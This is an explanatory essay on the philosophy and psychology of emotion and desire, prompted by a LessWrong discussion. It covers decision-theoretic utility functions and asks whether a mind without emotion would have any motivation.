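# Can emotions and desires be separated, and does changing a desire change an agent's utility function?

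## What are emotions, desires, preferences and utility functions?

Emotions and desires are states of mind closely connected to action. Someone who is afraid of a dog tends to back away from it, and someone who wants a drink of water tends to go and get one. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about how the two relate, and in particular about whether a person could live without emotions and still want things. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, describes an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for those the agent prefers. This raises the question of whether a person who changes one of her desires also changes her utility function, and so becomes an agent with different aims.

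These questions have some practical interest for people who try to become more rational, many of whom would like to lose their rage or anxiety without losing their goals. This concern came up on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, in the comments on DavidM's *Meditation, insight, and rationality. (Part 1 of 3)* (2011). DavidM argued that certain kinds of meditation repair faults in the mind whose products include attachment, craving and hatred. Some readers wondered what else this meditation would remove.

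One commenter held that desire is separate from the emotions that motivate, though related to them. The commenter therefore considered it helpful to control emotions, but thought that changing desires in effect changes one's utility function, and generally wanted to keep the desires. The commenter acknowledged that procrastination complicates this view. Another commenter replied that desire hardly differs from preference and that neither can be separated from emotion. In this view, purging the emotions would probably remove the desires too, leaving a person "indistinguishable from a computer in standby mode".

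The exchange contains two claims to test. The separation claim is that desires are distinct from emotions, so a person can safely control her emotions, but changing a desire changes her utility function. The standby claim is that desires depend on emotions, so a mind without emotions would want nothing and do nothing.

The two claims conflict less directly than the commenters supposed. Desire could be distinct from emotion and still be unable to last without it, as a candle flame is distinct from the wax but goes out when the wax runs out. In that case, the separation claim would be right that desires are not emotions, but wrong that a person could safely remove emotion and keep desire. The remark about utility functions is a separate issue, since it could be false even if desires and emotions were unrelated. Much depends on what the words mean, and people use most of them loosely in ordinary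 speech.

### Emotion and affect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses Nora, who wants a cup of tea, as its stock example. A small extension of her case is enough to distinguish the main terms. Suppose Nora goes to the kitchen and gets angry when she finds that her flatmate has finished the tea and put the empty tin back on the shelf.

Her anger is an emotion. She sees what the flatmate did as a slight, her heart beats faster, she has an unpleasant feeling, her jaw tightens, her thoughts keep returning to the tin, and she is ready to say something sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes the same mixture in a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker's fear includes an evaluation of the bear as dangerous, a rise in heart rate and blood pressure, an unpleasant feeling, a facial expression, a tendency to flee and attention fixed on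 the bear.

Theorists widely accept that typical emotions have these components but disagree about which are essential. One tradition identifies an emotion with a feeling; William James, its best-known modern representative, thought fear is the feeling of one's bodily changes as they happen. Others identify an emotion with an evaluation of the situation, or with a state that moves a person to act. Each approach has counterexamples, and neither philosophers nor scientists have an agreed definition. Part of the difficulty is that people call very different things emotions. Panic is an event, while hostility can be a lasting disposition. Rage comes with a strong urge to act, which is often absent in sadness. Ordinary speakers are split on whether boredom is an emotion.

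The choice of definition affects both claims. If a readiness to act is part of what makes a state an emotion, then taking away someone's emotions takes away some of her motivation by definition, which favors the standby claim. If emotions are only feelings, the separation claim looks much easier to defend. Settling either claim by definition would tell us little about people, so it seems better not to specify which component of emotion is essential. An emotion, then, is an episode such as fear, anger or joy that usually involves an appraisal, a feeling, a bodily change and a readiness to act.

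Affect is the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience. Nora's anger is unpleasant. Experiences that aren't emotions can have affect too, such as an unpleasant headache or a pleasant first sip of tea. Moods also have affect, but some theorists class them separately from emotions because a person can feel low or elated without feeling that way about anything. The difference between affect and emotion matters for the standby claim because "purging emotion" could mean ending episodes of anger and fear, after which a person might still enjoy tea and dislike headaches, or removing all affect, which would end that enjoyment and dislike as well.

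### Desire, preference and motivation

Nora wanted tea before she opened the tin and became angry. On the most widely held account, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Nora can have this disposition without acting on it, for example because she is asleep or wants something else more. Rival theories focus on pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or learning instead.

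Most theories treat the object of a desire as a state of affairs. "Nora wants tea" doesn't fully specify one, since it could mean that she wants to own some tea or to drink it, and soon or some day. If only drinking a cup in the near future would satisfy her, that is what she wants. Even this description may leave something out, because she could fairly complain if the tea were stale or contained arsenic. Utilities require the same care because they are assigned to outcomes, and drinking one cup of tea is a different outcome from drinking another if the cups differ in a way Nora cares about.

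A preference is a comparison, as when Nora prefers tea to coffee. People can have a preference between two things and want neither, as a patient may prefer having a tooth out to having a root canal. They can also want two things without having a settled view about which they prefer. So the commenter who said that desire and preference are nearly the same was speaking loosely, though the two are connected through the strength of desires. On the usual account, one desire is stronger than another if the agent would act on it when she believes she can satisfy either but not both, all else being equal. Someone who wants tea more strongly than coffee in this sense will also prefer tea to coffee when she has to choose.

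Motivation is what moves an agent to act, which may differ from what the agent judges good. Nora may think that tea this late will keep her awake and that she ought to go to bed, but still walk to the shop to buy some.

Everyday English blurs the distinctions between emotions, desires and preferences. "I feel like a cup of tea" and "I'd love one" both use words for feelings to express a desire, and "I'm afraid I'd prefer coffee" expresses a preference without any fear. The LessWrong thread contains a more serious case, in which a commenter defined preferences as conditions that make one feel good about the state of the universe when they hold and bad when they do not. The commenter had asked a local Buddhist group whether an enlightened person would feel the same whether or not a tyrant was torturing his people, and had not liked the answer. Someone objected to the definition because a person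 can like strawberry ice cream better than vanilla and not feel bad when there is only vanilla. Another reader pointed out that giving a negative value to atrocities is different from giving a positive value to one's own misery about them.

The first commenter conceded much of this, agreeing that moping about the tyrant's victims would help nobody and having no wish to do it. But the commenter still wanted to rank a peaceful country above one whose ruler commits war crimes. That ranking is a preference, and the definition of a preference doesn't include feelings. The commenter also insisted that the thought that the torture was unacceptable would never have come up without a flash of anger and some sympathetic pain. This is a claim about what causes preferences to arise and take effect in a mind. It may well be true, but we can't settle it by defining terms.

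### Belief, desire and the direction of fit

Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have contrasted beliefs and desires by their direction of fit. A belief is like a declarative sentence, which is true if it matches the world, whereas a desire is like an order, which someone carries out by changing the world to match it. For example, Nora wants a cup of tea and believes there is tea in the tin. When she opens the tin and finds it empty, she should drop her belief because it is false. The empty tin doesn't make her desire mistaken, though the desire may give her a reason to get more tea.

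Philosophers disagree about what this comparison literally means. Some take it to mean that beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. Others read it as a point about causes, since the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause a world that fulfils them. Philosophers also disagree about whether a single state could have both directions of fit. Those who take the possibility seriously call such states "besires".

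Emotions resemble both beliefs and desires. If a hiker fears a bear that is really a tree stump, the fear is mistaken, much as a belief would be. But the fear also includes an urge to change the hiker's distance from the stump.

This contrast helps explain why changing a desire worried the LessWrong commenter more than changing a belief would have. A person who gives up a false belief has corrected an error by a standard she already accepts, but when she stops wanting something for its own sake, it is often unclear what error, if any, she has corrected.

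### Kinds of desire

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. After finding the tea tin empty, Nora wants to go to the shop, but only to get tea. If she finds a fresh packet at the back of the cupboard, she will drop this instrumental desire without regret. A person can have both kinds of desire for the same thing. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly if the child did not.

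Philosophers sometimes add the realizer desire, which is a desire for an instance of something the person wants intrinsically. If Nora wants to be civil, she may want to hold her tongue with the flatmate because doing so is an instance of civility rather than a means to it.

Some desires are about other desires. Nora, for example, might want not to act on her desire to shout. Harry Frankfurt, who brought these second-order desires to philosophers' attention, thought that the ability to form them makes someone a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most second-order desires are probably instrumental, meaning that people want to restrain a desire because acting on it would get in the way of something else they want. The wish to be free of anger is often instrumental too. Someone who makes bad decisions when angry may want to be less angry so that she decides better,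 and in that case she hopes to keep the goals her decisions serve.

A last distinction is between standing desires, which currently have no effect on what a person thinks, feels or does, and occurrent desires, which do. Ben may want new skates for months before he buys them. For most of that time his desire is standing, but it becomes occurrent when it makes him stop at a shop window. Standing desires explain a good deal about how people react. If a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen catches Nora's eye and delights her, the natural explanation is that she already wanted to try new kinds of tea, although the desire had no effect on her a minute earlier. This is a problem for some philosophers, who regard only occurrent desires as real and treat standing desires as mere dispositions to produce them.

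So a person who no longer feels a pull towards something may still want it. The strength of a desire may also stay the same while a person's affective state changes. For example, a mother who is cheerful and wide awake may be quicker to help her daughter than when she is low or half asleep. Her mood and tiredness probably change how effectively her desire for her daughter's welfare guides her actions, not how strong that desire is. This gives some support to the claim that emotions and desires can be separated, but it falls well short of showing that a person's desires would survive the loss of all emotion.

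### The utility function

A list of someone's desires, even in order of strength, does not tell us what she will do when the results of her choices are uncertain. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, dealt with this problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. In the form that textbooks now use, their theorem rests on four axioms about an agent's preferences:

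- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some probability at which she is indifferent between having B for certain and taking a gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, when the rest of the two gambles is the same.

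Some of the axioms are easier to defend than others. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up where she began, with less money. Many people can't satisfy completeness, since someone may have no settled ranking of a career in music against one in medicine. Independence has drawn the most criticism. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people violate it, apparently because they give extra weight to an option that is certain.

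What the theorem proves is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a way to assign a number u(x) to each outcome x such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each utility weighted by its probability:

p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

The converse holds as well: anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

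A musician's career choices show how utilities are assigned. She prefers joining an orchestra to her present job, and her present job to unemployment. We assign the orchestra a utility of 1 and unemployment a utility of 0. To find the utility of her job, we ask what chance of the orchestra would make her indifferent between keeping the job and a gamble between the orchestra and unemployment. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. If it is 0.6, leaving a 0.4 chance of unemployment, the gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so her job also has a utility of 0.6.

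We can now use these numbers to predict choices she has not been asked to make. Suppose her employer is in trouble, and she has an even chance of keeping the job or becoming unemployed. By independence, we can replace the job in this gamble with a 0.6 chance of the orchestra and unemployment otherwise, which she regards as equally good. The gamble is then as good to her as a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of the orchestra, with unemployment otherwise. She would refuse to exchange it for a 0.25 chance of the orchestra with the same alternative. The general proof similarly reduces every gamble to a chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the larger chance.

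The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. Multiplying each of the original numbers by 50 and adding 10 gives 60, 40 and 10, which represent the same preferences. The gamble she finds as good as her job now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40, the same as the job. Her insecure position comes to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25, and the offer she would refuse comes to 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 22.5, so she still refuses it. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does a × u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other assignment does. Decision theorists therefore say that the function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. The zero and unit of a temperature scale can also be chosen freely, which is why Celsius and Fahrenheit can both be correct.

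Only some comparisons between utilities are therefore meaningful. The orchestra's utility is six times that of unemployment on the second scale (60 against 10), but this ratio is not meaningful, because unemployment has a utility of 0 on the first scale and the ratio is undefined there. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they are the same on both scales. The step from the job up to the orchestra is two thirds the size of the step from unemployment up to the job (0.4 against 0.6, and 20 against 30). A new scale must preserve these ratios as well as the order of the outcomes. The numbers 1, 0.9 and 0 keep the order but describe a more cautious person, who would want a 0.9 chance of the orchestra before she thought the gamble as good as her job. Since each person's scale has its own zero and unit, we cannot conclude from the numbers alone that two people who both assign 0.6 to their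 jobs value them equally.

A utility function in this sense describes preferences. It does not measure pleasure, and the theorem does not require the musician to calculate or feel anything. An agent with no emotions could have a utility function if it had preferences that satisfied the axioms. The standby claim implies that a human being without emotions would have no preferences, and decision theory cannot be used to check this. In the separation claim, changing one's utility function has to mean changing one's preferences, since the musician's number can go from 0.6 to 40 while her preferences stay the same. She may also dread the audition one week and look forward to it the next. If she would accept and refuse the same gambles in both weeks, the same utility function describes her throughout.

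## Are emotions made of desires, caused by them, or independent of them?

Desires often give rise to emotions. Nora would not have been angry about the empty tin if she had not wanted tea. People are sometimes happy because they got what they wanted, as Lauria and Deonna (2017) note in *The Nature of Desire*, and sometimes cry because they did not. But Nora's anger also brings a new desire, to say something sharp to her flatmate. Some philosophers go further and hold that a desire is part of the emotion itself. Whether she could lose her anger and keep her desires depends on which of these relations holds.

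According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Aristotle defined anger as a desire for revenge, accompanied by pain, on account of a real or imaginary slight. If he was right, anger contains a desire, and a person who lost every part of her anger would lose that desire too. But she could also stop being angry by losing only the pain, and she would still want revenge.

If emotions are caused by desires rather than made of them, a person can in principle remove an emotion without changing the desire that caused it. But the desire will keep producing emotions whenever the occasion arises, and the most obvious way to end them permanently is to stop wanting the thing. Someone who wants to keep the desire has to find a way to stop it from causing the emotions.

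An emotion might also produce new desires. A person without emotions would then keep the desires she already had but would not acquire new ones in this way. Or an emotion might make existing desires stronger or weaker. Someone who lost such an emotion would keep all her desires but might behave differently, because a different desire might now be the strongest.

Removing emotions would leave desires intact in every case only if the two were independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a minority view that comes close to this. On this view, fear of slipping on ice is an unpleasant feeling that isn't about anything, plus a separate thought about the ice. Most researchers reject this view because the fear itself seems to them to be about the ice.

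The other four relations can all hold in a single episode. Nora's desire for tea may cause her anger. The anger may include an urge to retaliate, give her a new desire to mention the tin, and weaken her desire to keep the peace.

### Emotion as belief plus desire

A person can judge that someone has wronged her and not be moved to do anything about it. This is awkward for philosophers who identify anger with such a judgement. Several of them, including Joel Marks in 1982, responded by defining an emotion as a combination of a belief and a desire.

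Fear is the simplest case. According to the theory, a walker is afraid of a dog when she believes it may bite her and wants it not to. Neither the belief nor the desire is enough alone. A trainer in a padded suit can believe that the dog will bite and not mind, and the walker wants dogs not to bite her even when there are none around. The belief explains what her fear is about, and the desire explains why she crosses the road. With the same belief, a different desire would make a different emotion. If two people believe that a candidate may win an election, the one who wants her to win is hopeful and the one who wants her to lose is afraid.

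In the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein's theory, beliefs and desires cause emotions instead of being parts of them. Suppose a voter wants her candidate to win but believes the candidate will lose, and then hears that the candidate has won. In his account, one mental mechanism compares the new belief with her old ones, detects a conflict and produces a signal that she experiences as surprise. Another compares the new belief with her desires, detects a match and produces a signal that she experiences as pleasure. The two experiences blend into happiness. Her attention turns to the result, and she drops the belief that her candidate would lose. Reisenzein thinks these mechanisms are innate and evolved to keep people's beliefs and desires up to date.

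The two versions differ on what it would take to remove an emotion. If fear is the belief and the desire, the walker can lose her fear only by losing one of them. In Reisenzein's version, she could keep both if something dulled the mechanism that compares them. Dulling it might cause other problems, since its signals also direct attention and update what a person believes and wants. A voter without those signals would presumably be slower to notice that she had got what she wanted.

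Horror films are a problem for the theory. A woman watching one wants to stay alive, but she doesn't believe that the monster can hurt her. If fear requires that belief, she isn't afraid, even if her heart is racing. Someone could accept this and say that she is only in a state resembling fear. That reply is less convincing for people who judge a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon to be safe but are afraid to step onto it, because some of them really do refuse. It seems better to weaken the requirement. Robert Roberts, for example, holds that an emotion is a way of seeing a situation in light of one's desires and aversions. A father who fears that a fire will hurt his daughter sees the fire as dangerous because he wants nothing bad to happen to her. A viewer can see a monster as dangerous without believing that it is. This view keeps the link between emotion and desire but loosens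 the link between emotion and belief, so a person may still have some of her fears after convincing herself that she is safe.

The theory also has trouble explaining why some people have the right belief and desire but stay calm. Nora may believe that the shop could be shut, want it to be open, and look up its hours without any fear. A weak desire could explain her calm, but not that of most drivers, who strongly want to avoid a fatal crash, believe that one could happen, and feel nothing much on the way to work. Reisenzein can explain the drivers' calm because, in his account, the signals arise when someone acquires a new belief, and drivers have known about the risk for years.

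The philosopher Andrea Scarantino devised a harder case, which Yip retells in *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*. Two men, Regular Matt and Twin Matt, are at a circus when a tiger escapes. Both want to get away alive, and both remember from a documentary that they should avoid eye contact and sudden movements. Regular Matt panics, forgets where the nearest exit is, stares at the tiger and runs wildly. Twin Matt, whose military training has conditioned him not to feel fear, walks quickly and calmly to the exit. Both men have only just learned that the tiger is loose, so the novelty of the belief can't explain the difference. Reisenzein could say that training has dulled the mechanism in Twin Matt. If so, the emotion can disappear while belief and desire stay the same, as the separation claim requires. But Twin Matt is hypothetical, so the case can't show that any real training has this effect.

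Some philosophers dealt with the calm cases by adding a feeling to the belief and desire. Fear then becomes a belief that something is dangerous, a desire to avoid it and, say, a sinking sensation in the stomach. As Helm points out in *Emotions and Motivation*, this makes it seem that only the belief and the desire are useful. Jerome Shaffer drew that conclusion in 1983. He could see no general justification for emotion and found it easy to imagine a world that would be much better without any. If emotions were built like this, someone who wanted to lose her rage but keep her goals would only have to get rid of the sensation.

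Peter Goldie objected to such "add-on" theories. Sheredos (2009), in *Motivating Emotional Content*, illustrates the objection with a woman who hits a man because he insulted her. Her desire to get back at him and her belief that hitting him would do it can explain the blow, but she could have had both, and hit him, without being angry. Goldie thought that an act done in anger is different throughout because the angry person thinks about its target with feeling. This seems true to experience, but it does not show that her desire to get back at him would vanish if she calmed down, and the example seems to work only if that desire could remain without the anger.

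Helm's own view threatens the separation claim more seriously. He holds that emotions are partly what makes something matter to a person. A father who cares about having a clean house gets angry when his children track mud into it, worries about whether he can clean up before his guests arrive, and is relieved when he does. If he rarely noticed the dirt, it would make no sense to say a clean house mattered to him. In this view he could still care without any one of these outbursts, but not without the whole pattern of emotions. Helm also distinguishes goals that matter to someone from mere goal-directedness, which he grants to a chess computer. The weak point is that his pattern includes judgements and desires as well as emotions. A man who always noticed the mud and cleaned it up without ever getting upset would seem to care about his floors. Helm needs a reason to deny this, and it is hard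 to find one that doesn't assume caring has to be felt.

### Emotion as readiness to act

William James thought that we are angry because we strike, rather than the reverse. John Dewey replied in the 1890s that if anger didn't help cause the blow, it would be hard to see why anyone cared so much about anger. Dewey thought that calling someone angry is mainly saying that the person is ready to act in certain ways. Theories that follow Dewey, called motivational theories, easily explain some familiar facts, such as why an employer who is angry with an employee is more likely to fire him than to buy him expensive concert tickets, an example Scarantino gives in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*. They also make it easier to study emotion in animals, because scientists can observe how animals behave even if they can't establish what the animals feel.

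The psychologist Robert Leeper argued in 1948 that emotions are motives, which arouse, sustain and direct activity, and that they disrupt behavior only when they are extremely intense. Elizabeth Duffy replied the same year that if emotions are motives, nothing distinguishes them from other motives. She wrote, "I search in vain for a definition of emotional processes" that would set them apart. Thirst and ambition also arouse, sustain and direct activity. If they count as emotions, the claim that nobody could act without emotion is trivially true, and we learn nothing from it about anger or fear.

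In 1967 Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, offered a way to tell emotions and desires apart. Someone with many goals can usually pursue them in turn, and Simon called whatever controls her attention at a given time "motivation". But an animal that always finished one task before starting the next would soon die, so it also needs a system that detects urgent needs while it is busy and can interrupt it to put a new goal first. Simon's examples of triggers include a loud noise that signals danger, intense hunger and the memory of a vicious insult. The interruption comes with bodily arousal, which the person also feels. Simon thought that much of what people call emotional behavior is closely connected with this system, and that any information-processing system, including a computer, could have such a system.

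Simon's proposal suggests an answer to Duffy, that emotional motivation is the urgent kind. The answer is imperfect. Hunger can interrupt people, though few would call it an emotion, and sadness often makes nothing seem urgent. But the proposal clarifies what someone would lose if she lost only her interruptions. Nora would still want tea and still want to live, but she might keep filling the kettle after the curtains caught fire because the danger wouldn't interrupt her.

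The psychologist Nico Frijda developed the most influential motivational theory, beginning in 1986. He identified emotions with changes in a person's readiness to act. The central cases are action tendencies, which he defined by their end result rather than by particular movements. The tendency in anger is to attack, which someone can do by shouting, spreading slander or reporting a person to the police. A person can hold back an action tendency while she considers whether she can and should act on it, whereas a reflex runs as soon as the stimulus occurs.

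People have many tendencies that aren't emotional, such as a habit of ordering spicy food in Thai restaurants. Frijda answered Duffy's problem by proposing that a tendency becomes an emotion when it has "control precedence". It then tends to interrupt other activities, keeps the person looking for a chance to act on it, prepares her mind and body to do so, and persists despite distractions once she has begun.

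Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni think an emotion is the experience of one's body being ready to act. In their view, different emotions are different attitudes, just as belief and desire are, and a person can take several of them toward the same fact. A father who hears of a shooting at a daycare center is afraid that his daughter is at daycare. On another day he is angry that she is there, because he and his ex-wife had agreed she would go to singing lessons. He feels his body prepare for avoidance in the first case and for retaliation in the second. On this account, a person who felt nothing would have no emotions, because these attitudes are feelings by definition.

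On Scarantino's theory, by contrast, a person could lose all emotional feeling and still have fear, with the same urgent tendency to get away. He identifies an emotion with a mechanism that evolved, biologically or culturally, to deal with an important recurring problem, such as danger or the need to repair a relationship. The mechanism makes a person ready to act. People usually feel something when it is active, but they need not.

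These theories make emotion and desire look very similar. The tendency to avoid danger that Frijda describes seems to fit the usual account of desire as a disposition to act. If it is a desire, then removing a person's fear of a dog removes her urgent desire to get away from it, but leaves the standing desire for safety that she had before she met the dog.

Critics doubt that every emotion involves a readiness to act. The woman at the horror film is afraid but stays in her seat. Regret and relief concern the past, which nobody can change, and grief tends to make people do less. Frijda answered some of these cases by counting mental activity as well. People who regret something, for example, keep returning to it and imagining what else they might have done. He described joy as free activation and sadness as a state in which a person stops engaging with the world.

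The same tendency can also belong to different emotions, as when one person avoids a rat out of fear and another out of disgust. And one emotion can lead to different tendencies. Someone angry with a colleague, for example, may attack her or avoid her. To cover both responses, we could describe anger more broadly, as a tendency to relate negatively to whatever gets in one's way, but the psychologist Agnes Moors has objected that such broad descriptions hardly predict anything. Many emotions seem to include something very like a desire, but some probably do not.

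### Tearing up a photograph

If emotions include or produce desires, we should be able to explain emotional actions the same way as other actions. In the Humean theory of motivation, every action comes from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, Nora goes to the shop because she wants tea and believes that the shop sells it. In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argued that some emotional actions have no such explanation. Jane, in a wave of anger at Joan, tears at Joan's photograph with her nails and gouges holes in the eyes. John, grieving for his wife, takes out her clothes and buries his face in them.

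When Jane tears the photograph in anger, she doesn't believe that she is hurting Joan, and she seems to have no further purpose. Explaining her action by a desire to vent her anger and a belief that tearing the photograph would do so makes her far more calculating than an angry person usually is. Hursthouse's cases persuaded many philosophers, including Sabine Döring, that emotions can move people to act without a belief and a desire.

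Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean theory, replied that Jane wants to tear the photograph and believes that she is tearing it by doing what she does. The explanation doesn't have to include a further purpose, and her anger explains why she has the desire. Goldie granted that she has this desire, but complained that the reply does not make clear why an angry person would want to do something so bizarre. Others objected that the reply is too easy, because a Humean can say of any action that the person wanted to do it.

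Yip tries to fill this gap with an account in which an emotion begins when someone appraises a situation, for example as dangerous or offensive. The appraisal prepares the body and changes which desires are active and how strong they are. Each emotion has a general function, which in the case of fear is to reach safety. Fear does this by directly strengthening specific desires, rather than by giving the person a desire for safety and leaving her to work out the means. Some of these desires are probably innate, such as the desire to move away from what one fears. Others come from experience, such as the desire to reach for one's phone, which frightened people have often found useful. Emotions can also weaken desires. Fear may make it seem less important to look brave, and sadness may weaken a wide range of desires while a person takes in a loss.

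Yip explains why Jane tears the photograph by saying that her desire to tear it became associated with anger as she grew up. Goldie had suggested that social constraints on attacking people lead us to satisfy the desire to attack in symbolic ways, and Döring had noted that ideas about how women should behave shape responses like tearing a photograph. Jane doesn't reason about any of this, but it is part of the history of her anger. Because that history is a matter of fact, we could in principle find out that Yip's explanation is wrong. This answers the charge that Humeans can invent a desire for every action, though Yip only sketches such a history.

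The account also explains why the two Matts behave so differently. Fear gives Regular Matt a very strong desire to put distance between himself and the tiger, stronger than his desire to be safe. Moving away from a threat usually satisfies both desires, but running from a tiger is dangerous. The stronger desire keeps his attention on the tiger, so he forgets the exit. Reminding him about eye contact doesn't help, because the advice serves his weaker desire. He hardly deliberates, because one desire outweighs the rest and he is certain how to satisfy it. Twin Matt wants to be safe just as much as Regular Matt does, but has no competing desire.

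Isaac Wiegman has objected that these states aren't desires at all. A desire to do something should normally end when the person sees that she has done it, but Jane may still be angry and destructive after the photograph is in pieces. An apology from Joan might be what would satisfy her anger. Yip replies that Jane may want to be destroying things connected with Joan, which is a desire to keep doing something rather than to finish it. More importantly, what would satisfy her anger differs from what would satisfy the desires it gives her. If Jane wanted to humiliate Joan in front of their colleagues and managed it, she would stop trying to humiliate her but might be as angry as before. The second reply seems right, and most people have had the experience it describes.

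Yip's best argument against the view that emotions bypass desire and trigger actions directly is that emotions can conflict. A man who has just been robbed by someone much larger may be angry enough to punch the thief and frightened enough to back away. He can't do both, and punching the thief would increase the danger, so something has to weigh the two against each other. Yip also cites a test described by Moors and her colleagues, in which experimenters change how much an outcome is worth, or how likely an action is to bring it about, and check whether the behavior changes. In most studies that met this standard, it did. Those results count against direct triggering in general, but some come from studies of how animals respond after a reward has lost its value, which is quite different from rage or grief.

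Scarantino thinks a separate emotional system controls actions like Regular Matt's. But this system checks whether the emotion's goal is compatible with the person's other goals and works out suitable ways to achieve it, which is very close to what beliefs and desires are supposed to do. Yip suspects the two of them may be describing the same thing in different words.

### Removing part of an emotion

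The bodily changes look like the easiest part to remove. If Regular Matt took a drug that only stopped him from trembling and sweating, there is no reason to think he would want anything different, unless James was right that the rest of the emotion depends on the body.

It is less clear what would happen without the unpleasant feeling. The psychologist Silvan Tomkins believed that hunger only makes a person aware that she needs food, and that she eats to relieve the distress of lacking it. If he was right, someone who lost the distress would know she needed food but do little about it. By contrast, Jennifer Corns and Robert Cowan argue from evidence in cognitive science that people can feel pleasure or pain without being motivated, and can be motivated without feeling either. *In Defense of Emotion-Based Approach to Moral Motivation* (Wang, 2023) accepts that emotions need not motivate by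 being pleasant or unpleasant, and argues that they motivate because they are action tendencies with goals. On that view, making Nora's anger less unpleasant would not by itself stop her from wanting to say something sharp.

The urge to act is the part of an emotion that most resembles a desire. Someone angry at her flatmate might lose that urge and still see what the flatmate did as a slight, but only if the two are separate states. Sheredos argues that they are one state with both directions of fit, meaning that it both represents the situation and motivates action. If so, she can't lose the urge and keep the perception. Bauer, a critic of such views, replies that states of this kind exist only in simple creatures such as bacteria and clams, and that people have two representations side by side. The case of Twin Matt, who recognizes the danger but has no urge to run, supports Bauer's view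 if such a person is possible.

So a person who lost her anger or fear could keep the desires that gave rise to it, such as the desire for tea or for safety, but would lose at least some of the desires it gave her. Some of the lost desires could be intrinsic, meaning that they aren't means to anything else. Jane's desire to tear the photograph is intrinsic while it lasts, though she might be glad to be rid of it. John's desire to bury his face in his wife's clothes also comes from an emotion and is intrinsic, but he might not want to lose it.

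## Would a mind without emotion have any motivation?

A person who loses her fear of a dog loses the urge to run from it but keeps her wish to be safe. The standby claim is about someone who loses every emotion at once, and its defenders expect all her wishes to go too. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Nobody has any motivation without desire.
- Nobody has any desire without emotion.
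- So a mind without emotion has no motivation.

The conclusion follows as long as "desire" and "emotion" each keep the same meaning throughout, but it is hard to find meanings that make both premises true. Philosophers who insist that all motivation needs desire usually count almost anything that moves a person as a desire, and it is then hard to see why every desire should need an emotion. But those who tie desire closely to feeling tend to allow that people can act without desire.

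### Three things a person could lose

"Purging emotion" could mean that a person stops having emotional episodes, stops having pleasant and unpleasant feelings, or stops caring about anything.

If "emotion" means episodes of anger, fear, joy or grief, a mind without emotion could probably still have motivation. Suppose Nora no longer has such episodes. She could still enjoy tea and dislike headaches, which seems enough to make her drink tea and treat her headaches. Most of what people do on an ordinary day, such as brushing their teeth or paying the rent, doesn't involve an emotional episode.

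Losing all pleasant and unpleasant feelings would be a greater loss, and its effects are harder to predict. Nora would no longer enjoy her tea or mind her headache. She might still have some emotions, depending on what an emotion is. In Scarantino's theory, she would be afraid of an escaped tiger if it made her urgently ready to get away, whatever she felt. The more serious dispute is whether she would want anything.

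If Nora stopped caring about anything, in the sense that she no longer had any goals, she would trivially have no motivation, since a person without goals doesn't pursue any. This should only worry someone who hopes to get rid of her rage if losing it would also make her lose her goals, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The standby claim probably appeals to people partly because they slide between these meanings. They picture a calm person, then a numb one, and then one who doesn't care whether she lives or dies.

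### Can a judgement move someone without a desire?

The premise that motivation needs desire goes back to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he divided reasoning into two kinds. Abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic, discovers relations between ideas. A merchant may add up his accounts, but the total matters to him only because he wants to settle his debts. Reasoning about causes tells people how to get things or avoid them. Someone may work out that she must reach the shop by nine to buy tea, but she won't go if she doesn't care about tea. Hume concluded that reason alone can't move anyone to act. It can only direct a motive that comes from somewhere else, which he called a passion.

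It isn't clear that Hume supports the whole argument. He thought that many passions arise from the prospect of pleasure or pain, but he distinguished violent passions, such as rage at an injury, from calm ones, such as kindness to children and the love of life. Calm passions disturb the mind so little that people know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. They can also overcome violent passions, which Hume equated with strength of mind. So on his account someone could lose her rages and panics and still have motives. It is less clear whether she would still have them if she lost all feeling, because Hume doesn't say that calm passions involve no feeling.

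Michael Smith's modern version relies on direction of fit. When Nora goes to the shop for tea, she has a goal, which means she is in a state that disposes her to change the world to fit that goal. Smith counts any state with this direction of fit as a desire, so anyone who acts for a reason has a desire. On this broad definition, an accountant's settled aim of filing a return on time is as much a desire as a craving for gin, even if she feels nothing about the return.

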